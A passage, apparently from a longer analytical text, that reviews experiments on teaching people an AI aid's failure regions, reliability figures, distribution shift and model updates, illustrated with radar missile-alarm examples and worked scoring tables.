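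A greedy choice may not be the best combination, but Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can be. Let *L*₀ be the number of mistakes before teaching, *L*\* the number after the best possible set of lessons, and *L* the number after a greedy set of the same size. If every region is perfectly consistent, then

*L*₀ − *L* ≥ (1 − 1/*e*)(*L*₀ − *L*\*),

so greedy selection achieves at least 63 per cent of the possible improvement. If the best nine lessons would cut 30 mistakes to 10, the greedy nine leave at most about 17. The proof assumes that learners apply each lesson exactly as far as the software intended.

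Real learners decide for themselves how widely to apply an example, so the teaching tries to guide them. The learner first answers the example, then sees the correct answer, the aid's answer and whether to rely on the aid. The learner then sees two more cases, one barely inside the region where the same decision holds and one at its border that calls for the opposite decision. After also seeing the words that matter most in the region, the learner writes a rule for it. A radar instructor could do much the same with two recorded tracks, one on each side of a corridor's edge.

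### Half of them found the rule

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages or let a simulated AI answer for them. The passages fell into 11 topics, such as plants, films and politics. On each topic the AI was either always right or always wrong, so the boundary of its errors was about as clean as it could be.

Fifty workers learned from nine examples chosen by the method. Another 50 studied examples chosen by LIME, a technique that highlights the words behind an AI's output. The last 50 had no teaching but, unlike the others, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

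| Average score on 15 questions | Taught by the method | Taught with LIME | Not taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Teaching made up for not seeing the AI's answers but gave no further benefit. Half of the 50 workers taught by the method wrote correct lessons, along the lines of "the AI is bad at plants", compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME. Others wrote rules that were too narrow or concerned the wrong feature, such as whether the question used the same phrases as the passage.

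The 25 workers with correct lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the other 25 scored 53.5. The lessons may have caused the difference, but people who write careful lessons may also answer questions more carefully.

The way the successful learners used their lessons is more worrying for premise 2, that people who know an aid's failure conditions rely on it better. If they had let the AI answer only on its good topics, they would have scored 100 on those questions. If they had picked questions for it at random, they would have scored 46.7, the AI's average. They scored 53.4, even though the lessons they had written were on the screen. The teaching left out two topics, but that can't explain much of the shortfall, because the taught group as a whole did about as badly on the topics it had studied (51.4).

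### Descriptions written by a language model

The learners who failed to find the rule might have done better if they had been told it. In a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the descriptions. The software represents each case as a list of numbers, so that pictures and sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and searches the resulting space for regions. It then gives the language model captions of 15 cases inside a region and five outside, and prompts it for a short description that separates them.

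The first description is usually too loose, so the software looks for counterexamples. It finds the case outside the region that fits the description best and the case inside that fits it worst, adds both to the lists and requests a new description. One region contained motorways at night with no cars. The first description included night and weather but not the empty road, because captions rarely describe what is absent. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description was of a clear and uncongested motorway at night.

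The researchers tested the result on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with help from a real neural network. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5.

| Correct answers (per cent) | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
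| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With AI, after lessons on regions | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With AI, after lessons, with reminders on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| With AI and reminders, but no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |

People who had taken the lessons did significantly better on traffic lights than those who had not, and they also beat the always-accept baseline of 79. They took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. This is the best result so far for written failure conditions because it comes from a real network and the errors that network actually made.

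It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples from regions found by a different method, with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4. The 2.2-point difference between this group and the fully taught one could easily be chance, given standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4. Practice with feedback may therefore account for much of the improvement.

Everyone in the study also received a card listing the AI's accuracy on various groups of photographs, including 86 per cent for photographs with no traffic lights and 62 per cent for those with one to four. The difference is large, but participants could not apply it directly because they were trying to find out whether the photograph contained a traffic light.

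The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI outperformed the people by too much for the lessons to help, and that its written explanations often included signs of uncertainty, so people already had some warning of possible errors.

### Warnings attached to the case

Cabrera and colleagues displayed a warning on each case from a region where the AI was weak, so people did not have to remember or recognise the region. They recruited 225 online workers and excluded 16 from the analysis. Each worker judged 30 cases of one kind: hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images, or birds. The AI's answers were fixed in advance so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak region and one of five in another. A typical warning gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case as 20 per cent.

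On reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people with no AI, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings. Only one of the six weak groups showed a clear benefit from the warnings. The AI tended to confuse two species of woodpecker that people could tell apart on their own. People who saw only the AI's answer went along with its mistakes, while those who also saw the warning did not.

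The warnings could add little for the satellite images, because people could classify about 90 per cent of them unaided and noticed the AI's errors anyway. More surprisingly, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the two groups of reviews where the AI did poorly, which were short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20 per cent of the time, anyone who gives the opposite answer will be right 80 per cent of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think that people didn't know what to do with the information. The instruction "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than the failure condition "20 per cent accurate".

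Accuracy on reviews rose by about 0.6 percentage points per case as people worked through the 30 cases with warnings. Some people may have been working out the instruction for themselves.

The researchers also argue that warnings made people rely more on the AI for cases outside the groups they were warned about, because its errors seemed confined to those groups. This effect would be useful, but on ordinary cases the people who received warnings differed significantly only from people who had no AI.

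### A region with 40 per cent of the errors

Even a well-chosen condition will miss some errors. Suppose the second crew's network raises 1,000 missile alarms, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and engineers discover that 40 of the wrong ones are on tracks first detected at short range. How much the crew gains from a condition covering those tracks depends on how many correct alarms are also on them. With the usual payoffs, 1 for accepting a correct alarm and −4 for accepting a wrong one, accepting every alarm scores 500.

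| Alarms in the region | Wrong alarms in the region | Score if the crew overrides the region |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 650 |
| 100 | 40 | 600 |
| 200 | 40 | 500 |
| 400 | 40 | 300 |

The condition covers 40 per cent of the errors in every row. It is worth putting on a card as a reason to override only if the region contains fewer than 200 alarms, because in a larger region the crew would dismiss too many real warnings.

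In the row with 100 alarms, the crew that knows the condition scores 600 points, compared with 900 points for a crew that could spot every error. The crew that knows the condition still accepts 900 alarms, of which 60, or one in 15, are wrong. A crew that took the card for a complete list would treat those 900 alarms as safe and might stop looking at the tracks themselves. If accepting a wrong alarm lost 20 points instead of 4, the crew should accept an alarm only if it had at least a 95 per cent chance of being right. The alarms outside the region are right 93 per cent of the time, so the card alone would not justify accepting any of them.

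Engineers can look for a second region among the remaining 60 errors, but it will usually be smaller than the first. Mozannar and colleagues simulated a person doing the traffic-light task who followed the guidance for ten regions exactly and, outside them, chose at random, with equal odds, between their own answer and the AI's. The simulated team still misjudged 17.8 per cent of the photographs, compared with roughly 21 per cent for the AI alone.

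### Regions nobody can name

Slice discovery is the search for groups of cases on which a model does badly. The software may find a real group in which people can see no common theme. Before their first experiment, Mozannar and colleagues looked for weak regions in a leading question-answering model. They found no topic on which it was clearly worse. It did significantly worse on one cluster of questions, but they could see no theme in them. Another cluster did have a theme, which was what two people or things have "in common". They decided that the model's regions of error were too few and too small for their purpose, so they simulated an AI instead.

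For a crew with that model, the strong reading of premise 3 would be nearly true. The traffic-light network's failure conditions seem to have been easier to teach, so how well that reading holds depends on the classifier and has to be checked for each one.

Software can also miss regions that people would recognise at once. In the follow-up, the researchers planted regions in simulated data, making the AI good in daylight and bad on motorways, for example. They then scored how well the regions found by the software matched the planted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Their method scored 0.02 on the driving photographs, 0.07 on a collection of everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. The other methods they tested did not do much better. Even a fluent description of a badly drawn region may direct people to the wrong cases.

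The descriptions were checked separately, on sets of pictures that all contained the same kind of object. The language model wrote "fruit" when it saw only pictures of apples, and "apple" when it also saw pictures from outside the set. The scoring was automatic, though, and a good match with "apple" doesn't show whether two operators would agree that a particular track "descends unevenly".

Disagreement of that kind can greatly reduce the benefit of knowing the condition. In the original example, the crew that overrode all 20 alarms inside the return corridor scored 70, whereas accepting everything scored 50. If the region had a vaguer edge, the crew might recognise only 80 per cent of the alarms inside it and mistake 10 per cent of those outside for members. Their score would then be 59, a loss of more than half the benefit. An instructor could measure this disagreement before issuing a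 card by giving trainees the description and a set of unfamiliar tracks and asking which tracks it covers.

### How many conditions a person can use

The experiments taught people seven, nine or ten regions and tested them straight afterwards, so they don't show how many an operator would remember a month later. A short list may be enough. In a simulation with small photographs of ten kinds of object, Mozannar and colleagues raised accuracy from 91.0 to 96.3 per cent with four lessons, and ten more lessons added only 0.2 points. But the simulated person never forgot or misapplied a lesson. They also classified six kinds of object perfectly and guessed on the rest, which made the right regions to teach unusually simple.

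Instead of relying on people's memory, the aid can check the conditions and display the relevant one, as Cabrera's did. The results for on-screen reminders are not encouraging. In the traffic-light task, people who had both lessons and reminders pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 66.5 per cent of photographs and were slightly less accurate than people who had only the lessons, who pressed it on 25.5 per cent. On exam questions, reminders without lessons added 6 seconds to each question and seemed to lower accuracy by 5 points, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

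If the software can recognise the region, it may not need to involve the operator. Engineers can train a system to decide for each case whether the person or the AI should answer. In the simulation with small photographs, one such system scored 97.1 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent for the person with 14 lessons. Mozannar and colleagues reply that law or accountability may require a person to decide, and that a person may have information the machine lacks or notice an error nobody foresaw. The radar crew, for instance, can make a radio call. If an operator has no such information and no other way to check, it would be simpler to build the condition into the aid.

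Engineers could also try to remove the fault, but the data needed may be expensive, and developers in interviews cited by Cabrera and colleagues described fixing one problem only for the model to start failing elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues see written descriptions of a model's failures as a way for people to work with an imperfect model in the meantime.

### Finding errors when missiles are rare

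All these methods need labelled errors from cases the network was not trained on. The driving photographs came from a set of 10,000. An air force may have thousands of recordings of friendly aircraft but very few of missiles.

With a small collection of recordings, the software is likely to find weak regions that don't exist. If the network is wrong about 10 per cent of alarms in every region and the software examines 1,000 separate groups of 20 alarms, about 11 groups will contain six or more errors by chance. Each would look like a region where the network is wrong about at least 30 per cent of alarms, which is bad enough for the crew to override it. The only protection is to test a suspected region on new recordings before anyone teaches it to the crew.

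The method also requires information about how accurate people are without the AI. In another simulation, Mozannar and colleagues taught 30 examples to a simulated person who relied on the AI too much. When the examples were chosen with full information about this person, the person's accuracy ended up 6.4 percentage points below the best possible, compared with 16.7 points without teaching. Leaving out information about the person's habits made little difference, but the gap was 13.5 points when the method lacked information about where the person tended to err. To collect that information for a radar, operators would have to classify a large set of recorded tracks unaided, which would take time but could be done without an enemy present.

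False alarms are the easier errors to study, because any alarm on a flight known to be friendly is false. If a network raised a false alarm on one friendly flight in 200, recordings of the 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 war would yield about 205 errors, enough to look for patterns and check them.

Missed missiles are much harder to describe than false alarms. If a network misses 5 per cent of missiles, engineers need about 400 recordings of real ones to collect 20 misses. With 30 recordings and no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent, and there would be no errors to describe. Simulated missiles would help only as far as they resemble real ones on the radar. So engineers could probably tell crews where false alarms cluster long before they could tell them which missiles the network fails to recognise.

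## Reliability figures, new conditions and retrained models

If engineers find no failure condition worth teaching, they can still tell the crew how often the network is wrong. They can give one figure for all its alarms, or separate figures for situations the crew can recognise, such as rain or darkness. If engineers choose these situations before looking at the errors, they are less likely to teach the crew a weakness that appeared only by chance.

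### One figure or several

Suppose the second crew's network raised 1,000 alarms in tests and 900 were right. That rate, 0.9, is above the crew's threshold of 0.8, so if they know nothing else they should accept every alarm. The crew can therefore decide whether to use the aid from a single figure, but that figure gives them no reason to treat one alarm differently from another.

Suppose the engineers sort the same alarms by weather. In clear conditions, 672 of 700 were right, or 96 per cent. When rain cluttered the radar picture, 228 of 300 were right, or 76 per cent. The engineers then divide the cluttered alarms by the range at which the radar first detected the track. At long range, 180 of 200 were right, but at short range only 48 of 100 were. The scores use the crew's usual payoffs of 1 and −4.

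| What the crew knows (per cent of alarms right) | Alarms to override | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall: 90 | None | 500 |
| Day: 91; night: 89 | None | 500 |
| Clear: 96; clutter: 76 | 300 | 560 |
| Clear: 96; clutter, long range: 90; clutter, short range: 48 | 100 | 660 |

The separate figures for day and night are accurate, but they don't improve decisions because both are above the threshold. A breakdown improves decisions only when the figure for some alarms is on the other side of the threshold from the overall figure.

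Reliability figures for more specific conditions need more data. With 228 correct alarms out of 300, the true rate could plausibly be from 71 to 81 per cent, so the engineers can't be sure that the crew should override every alarm in clutter. They can be much surer about short-range clutter, where the plausible range is 38 to 58 per cent. But six conditions with two possible values each make 64 combinations, and 1,000 alarms would provide an average of only about 16 for each.

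Engineers should also report false alarms and missed missiles separately. Suppose two networks each misclassify 100 of 10,000 tracks, 200 of which are missiles. Both are 99 per cent accurate. The first raises 90 false alarms and misses 10 missiles, so only 68 per cent of its alarms are right, but just one in 972 of the tracks it passes as harmless is a missile. The second raises 10 false alarms and misses 90 missiles, so 92 per cent of its alarms are right, but about one in 110 of the tracks it passes is a missile. A crew using the first network needs to check its alarms, while a crew using the second needs to keep watching the tracks it passes.

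*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how this kind of imbalance affects trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. A well-known danger is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore an alarm that has often been false. Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect, so a reliability figure may be worth giving to a crew even when the crew cannot use it to tell which alarms are false.

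### Telling people the figure

People do not always use reliability figures well. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) reports an experiment in which 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Some had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time, and these students knew its accuracy. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) report in *A Framework of Automation Use* that each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second. The aid then showed its answer, and the students took as long as they liked to give their own.

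The students' error score was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The score is roughly the chance that, given one slide with a soldier and one without, a student's answers and confidence ratings would rank the slide without a soldier as more likely to contain one. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that overreliance was more common than underreliance, however reliable the aid was.

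The gap between the two scores doesn't prove that the students relied on the aid too much. Anyone who gives advice some weight will make more errors when the advice is wrong. It is more worrying that the same pattern appeared at every level of reliability. If a student is right with probability *a*, the aid is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the aid is right when they disagree is

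*r*(1 − *a*) / (*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)).

When a student who is right 80 per cent of the time alone disagrees with the aid, the best aid has a 69 per cent chance of being right and the worst has a 27 per cent chance. She should therefore side with the best aid and against the worst. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that the students might have responded more to reliability if they had been told about it throughout the task, for instance by feedback after each slide.

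In related experiments, students erred in the other direction. They recorded their own answer before they saw the aid's, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them money on ten random slides. Overall accuracy rates are the right basis for this choice, because it covers all ten slides. Yet among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. The stakes were small. Each correct answer earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons, so a student who was right 80 per cent of the time would have gained only 50 cents, on average, by switching to an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time.

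Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had more success with reliability figures. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their experiments on a device that identifies friendly soldiers. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

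To judge whether people relied on the device too much, Wang and colleagues compared people's readiness to shoot with the best possible readiness at each level of reliability. In an invented example, half the people a soldier meets are enemies, the rest are friends, and 80 per cent of the friends' transponders reply. Out of 100 people, 50 enemies and 10 friends give no reply, so the odds that an unidentified person is an enemy are 5 to 1. If only 60 per cent of the transponders reply, the odds fall to 2.5 to 1. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, holding fire is justified only when what the soldier sees favours "friend" by more than these odds. A soldier who is equally ready to shoot in both cases must therefore be misjudging the device in at least one of them.

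Participants found it hard to estimate the device's reliability. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. When the researchers disclosed its true reliability, people trusted and relied on it appropriately. In a later experiment, people relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its identification than when it showed them separately. The reliability figure may have been easier to use with this device than in the slide experiment because most of the doubt was about one answer, the missing reply.

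### Soldiers and learned aids

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested a similar device with 12 military police firing live ammunition at targets that popped up 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones in a different camouflage pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light. They had no aid, a perfect aid or one described to them as 60 per cent reliable.

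The description "60 per cent reliable" was true of the less reliable aid, but it was a poor guide to what either of its answers meant. The aid answered "friend" for three of the five friendly targets, or 60 per cent, and "unknown" for everything else. Its "friend" answers were always right. Of the 12 targets it labelled "unknown", 10 were enemies, or 83 per cent, compared with 67 per cent of all targets. If "unknown" counts as "enemy", the aid was right about 13 of the 15 targets, or 87 per cent.

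Soldiers shot significantly more friendly targets with the darkest goggles and no aid than in any other condition. The aid did not detectably slow them or make them miss more enemies. After each run, they also reported how much they had relied on the aid and on their own eyes. Their answers depended on the goggles but did not differ significantly between the two aids. With only 12 soldiers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Trusting a "friend" answer equally from both aids was also sensible, since neither aid ever gave that answer wrongly.

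This aid followed a written rule that classified a target as a friend if it replied. Very few published experiments have given trained military operators a learned target-recognition aid. One is the sonar study by Richard and colleagues, in which saliency maps did not help experts classify mines.

Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a summary of two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions. Participants were averse to following the system, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion, and the researchers report that explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

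The researchers treat these findings as evidence against the common fear that soldiers will defer to machines. But reluctance when many civilians could die may simply be good judgement. Accepting a wrong recommendation would then do far more harm than it would in an empty desert, so an operator should demand more certainty. Whether explanations helped depends on whether the recommendations people became more willing to accept were correct.

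### When conditions change

A reliability figure from a test describes performance under the conditions of that test. Suppose the second crew moves to a rainier place, where 70 per cent of the alarms come in clutter instead of 30 per cent. If the network is still right 96 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 76 per cent in clutter, its overall rate falls from 90 to 82 per cent. A crew that accepts everything now scores 100 points per 1,000 alarms, but a crew that overrides the alarms in clutter scores 240. Separate figures for clear conditions and clutter therefore remain useful when only the mix of situations changes, but not when something changes within a situation, for example when an ally starts to fly a new drone in clear weather.

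*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested people and an AI on inputs unlike those in the AI's training data. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial in one task, and whether defendants would commit another crime within two years in another. In the third, they read short biographies and picked each person's profession. The researchers trained the AI only on older defendants or longer biographies, then also tested it on younger defendants and shorter biographies.

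Each task had 1,296 online participants, divided equally among six conditions. Some worked entirely alone. Others trained with the AI's predictions and explanations, and some of these people could also see both during the test. Each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of the people who worked alone and the AI's accuracy on the same cases.

| Task and cases | People alone | AI alone |
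|---|---|---|
| Release terms: aged 25 or over (familiar) | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Release terms: under 25 (unfamiliar) | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| New crime: aged 26 or over (familiar) | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| New crime: under 26 (unfamiliar) | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession: longer biography (familiar) | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Profession: shorter biography (unfamiliar) | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people did worse than the AI alone in every condition, whether or not they had its help. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, mainly because the AI did worse, but people did not significantly outperform it in any condition.

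The unfamiliar cases are easy to describe. In the task about release terms, people could have used a short description, "the defendant is under 25", to identify cases where the AI was little better than chance. But they would still have had no better way to decide, because they were right only 56 per cent of the time by themselves. A radar crew that can call the pilot has a much better alternative to relying on the aid.

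People agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on the younger defendants, and they were less likely to give the same wrong answer when it was wrong about whether one of them would break the release terms. Both differences also appeared among people who had never seen the AI's predictions, so these differences are weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' interpretation that people seemed to recognise that the AI was less reliable on these cases.

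When classifying biographies, people agreed with the AI slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases, even though it was less accurate on them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short text may leave people unsure and more willing to follow advice. But people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies, which counts against that explanation. The extra agreement was mainly with correct predictions, so it probably did little harm.

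Letting participants change the AI's inputs did not help either. Some could alter a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. In the defendant tasks, these participants were more likely than those who saw fixed explanations to find the AI's help useful during the test, but they were no more accurate.

The experiment is not a guide to how much accuracy an aid will usually lose in new conditions. Liu and colleagues chose the dividing lines to make the AI's accuracy fall as much as possible, and of five samples of cases they chose the one with the largest fall. The AI was also a simple linear classifier, not a neural network.

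A crew can use a known reliability figure to notice a change itself. If 96 per cent of alarms in clear weather are right, three or more false ones in a run of ten will occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. If the rate has fallen to 76 per cent, this will happen about 44 per cent of the time. Reporting whenever three in any ten alarms are false is therefore a fairly good way to catch such a drop, provided the crew finds out which alarms were false.

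An explicit rule like this may be needed because people can be slow to change how they use a machine. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated juice-pasteurisation plant and could control each part by hand or leave it to the automation. Participants rarely changed that choice during a session, even after a failure.

### When the network changes

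Engineers may respond to new conditions by retraining the network. This changes which errors it makes, so what the crew has learned about them may no longer be true. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an aid's advice about elderly patients. The developers replace the aid, which is 95 per cent accurate, with one that is 98 per cent accurate but errs on elderly patients. The new aid is more accurate overall, but the doctor still trusts its advice about these patients.

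Bansal and colleagues tested this in the assembly-line game, with the same payoffs of 4 and −16 cents for accepting Marvin's advice. The advice was correct for 80 per cent of the objects at first, and an update halfway through the 150 rounds raised this to 85 per cent. Some workers got a compatible update, meaning one that introduced no new errors. For example, if Marvin's advice had been wrong for blue squares, it might now be wrong only for small blue squares. Other workers got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin used to classify correctly.

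The compatible update raised workers' scores, but the incompatible one lowered them below those of workers who received no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

An update can sharply reduce the earnings of someone who had learned the old error pattern perfectly. Before the update, she overrides Marvin on the 20 objects in every 100 that it gets wrong and earns 320 cents from the other 80. If the updated Marvin is wrong about 15 objects, all among the 80 she has learned to trust it on, she still accepts those 80 answers, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong. She also still overrides the old 20, which earns her nothing. Her earnings fall to 20 cents, while someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would earn 100.

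She can relearn the pattern, and workers' scores settled again after the disruption. Once she knows the new errors, she can earn 340 cents per 100 objects, 20 more than before the update. But if she needs 20 objects to learn them and earns at the lower rate meanwhile, she loses about 60 cents, which takes another 300 objects to recover. The game ended 75 objects after the update, so it may have been too short for Marvin's higher accuracy to make up for the loss. A radar crew might need years to make up for theirs, because they see far fewer alarms and often don't learn which were false.

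Ordinary retraining does not prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They define a compatibility score as

*C* = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

The average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, even though the versions trained on more data were better overall. By this formula, a score of 0.40 means that the new version fails on 60 per cent of the cases that the old one got right, which would be surprising for a better classifier. Bansal and colleagues also write that the score is 0 when all of the new version's errors are new. That description fits a different measure, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. A score of 0.40 would then mean that 60 per cent of the new version's errors were new. A crew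 would have a lot to relearn either way.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors more heavily during training. In one method that Bansal and colleagues propose, developers multiply the penalty by 1 + *λ* for each case that the old version got right, so a *λ* of 2 triples it. Other penalties stay the same. The researchers found that developers could often make an update more compatible with the old version while losing little accuracy, but that high compatibility could require a much larger loss.

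The update does not have to avoid every new error. If the crew already overrides all alarms in the return corridor, a new false alarm there won't mislead them. Developers who know what operators have learned can therefore concentrate on preventing new errors in the cases where operators trust the aid.

### When the rules change

A written rule can also fail when conditions change. Suppose an ally begins to fly fast drones that dive steeply towards an airfield behind the first crew's radar and carry no transponder. The four-line rule will label them as missiles. But once the crew hears about the drones, they can check the four clauses and see that the drones meet them all. The second crew would need engineers to run recordings of the drones through the network to find out how it labels them.

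A rule's reliability figures also go out of date, but they can sometimes be recalculated without a new test. In Kogler's experiment, an "unknown" target was an enemy 10 times in 12. With five enemies and ten friends instead, the same aid would call all five enemies and four of the friends "unknown", so an unknown target would be an enemy only 5 times in 9. This calculation assumes that transponders fail as often as before, which may be wrong. Kogler reports an earlier estimate that the real hardware was nearly 99 per cent reliable, but notes that friendly troops may have damaged transponders, flat batteries or no transponder.

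Engineers can also describe a change to a short rule precisely. If they lower the angle that counts as a steep descent from 35 to 25 degrees, they can tell the crew that tracks descending at 25 to 35 degrees can now raise an alarm. The crew can then work out what kind of new errors to expect. Loosening a clause can add false alarms, but it cannot make the aid miss a missile that it used to catch. Retraining a network can make it miss missiles that it used to catch.

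This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. Suppose an aid has 300 rules and applies the first one that fits. A new rule in tenth place can classify tracks that any of the later rules used to classify, so a one-line change may have effects that no operator could work out. The Patriot battalion's director did not anticipate the interaction of only two rules. An update can also change the aid's classifications without changing its rules. If new radar software makes every measured speed 5 per cent higher, the speed clause will include slower aircraft, although its wording in the manual is the same.

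Engineers can run the old and new versions of a long rule set, or of a network, on the same recorded tracks and describe where the labels differ. The crew would then receive a notice about the aid's behaviour instead of its rules. Such a comparison covers only the kinds of track in the recordings. If 10,000 tracks show no change of a certain kind, that change could still affect up to about 3 in 10,000 similar tracks. With written rules, engineers can also use logic to search for any combination of measurements whose label would change, including combinations that no radar has recorded.
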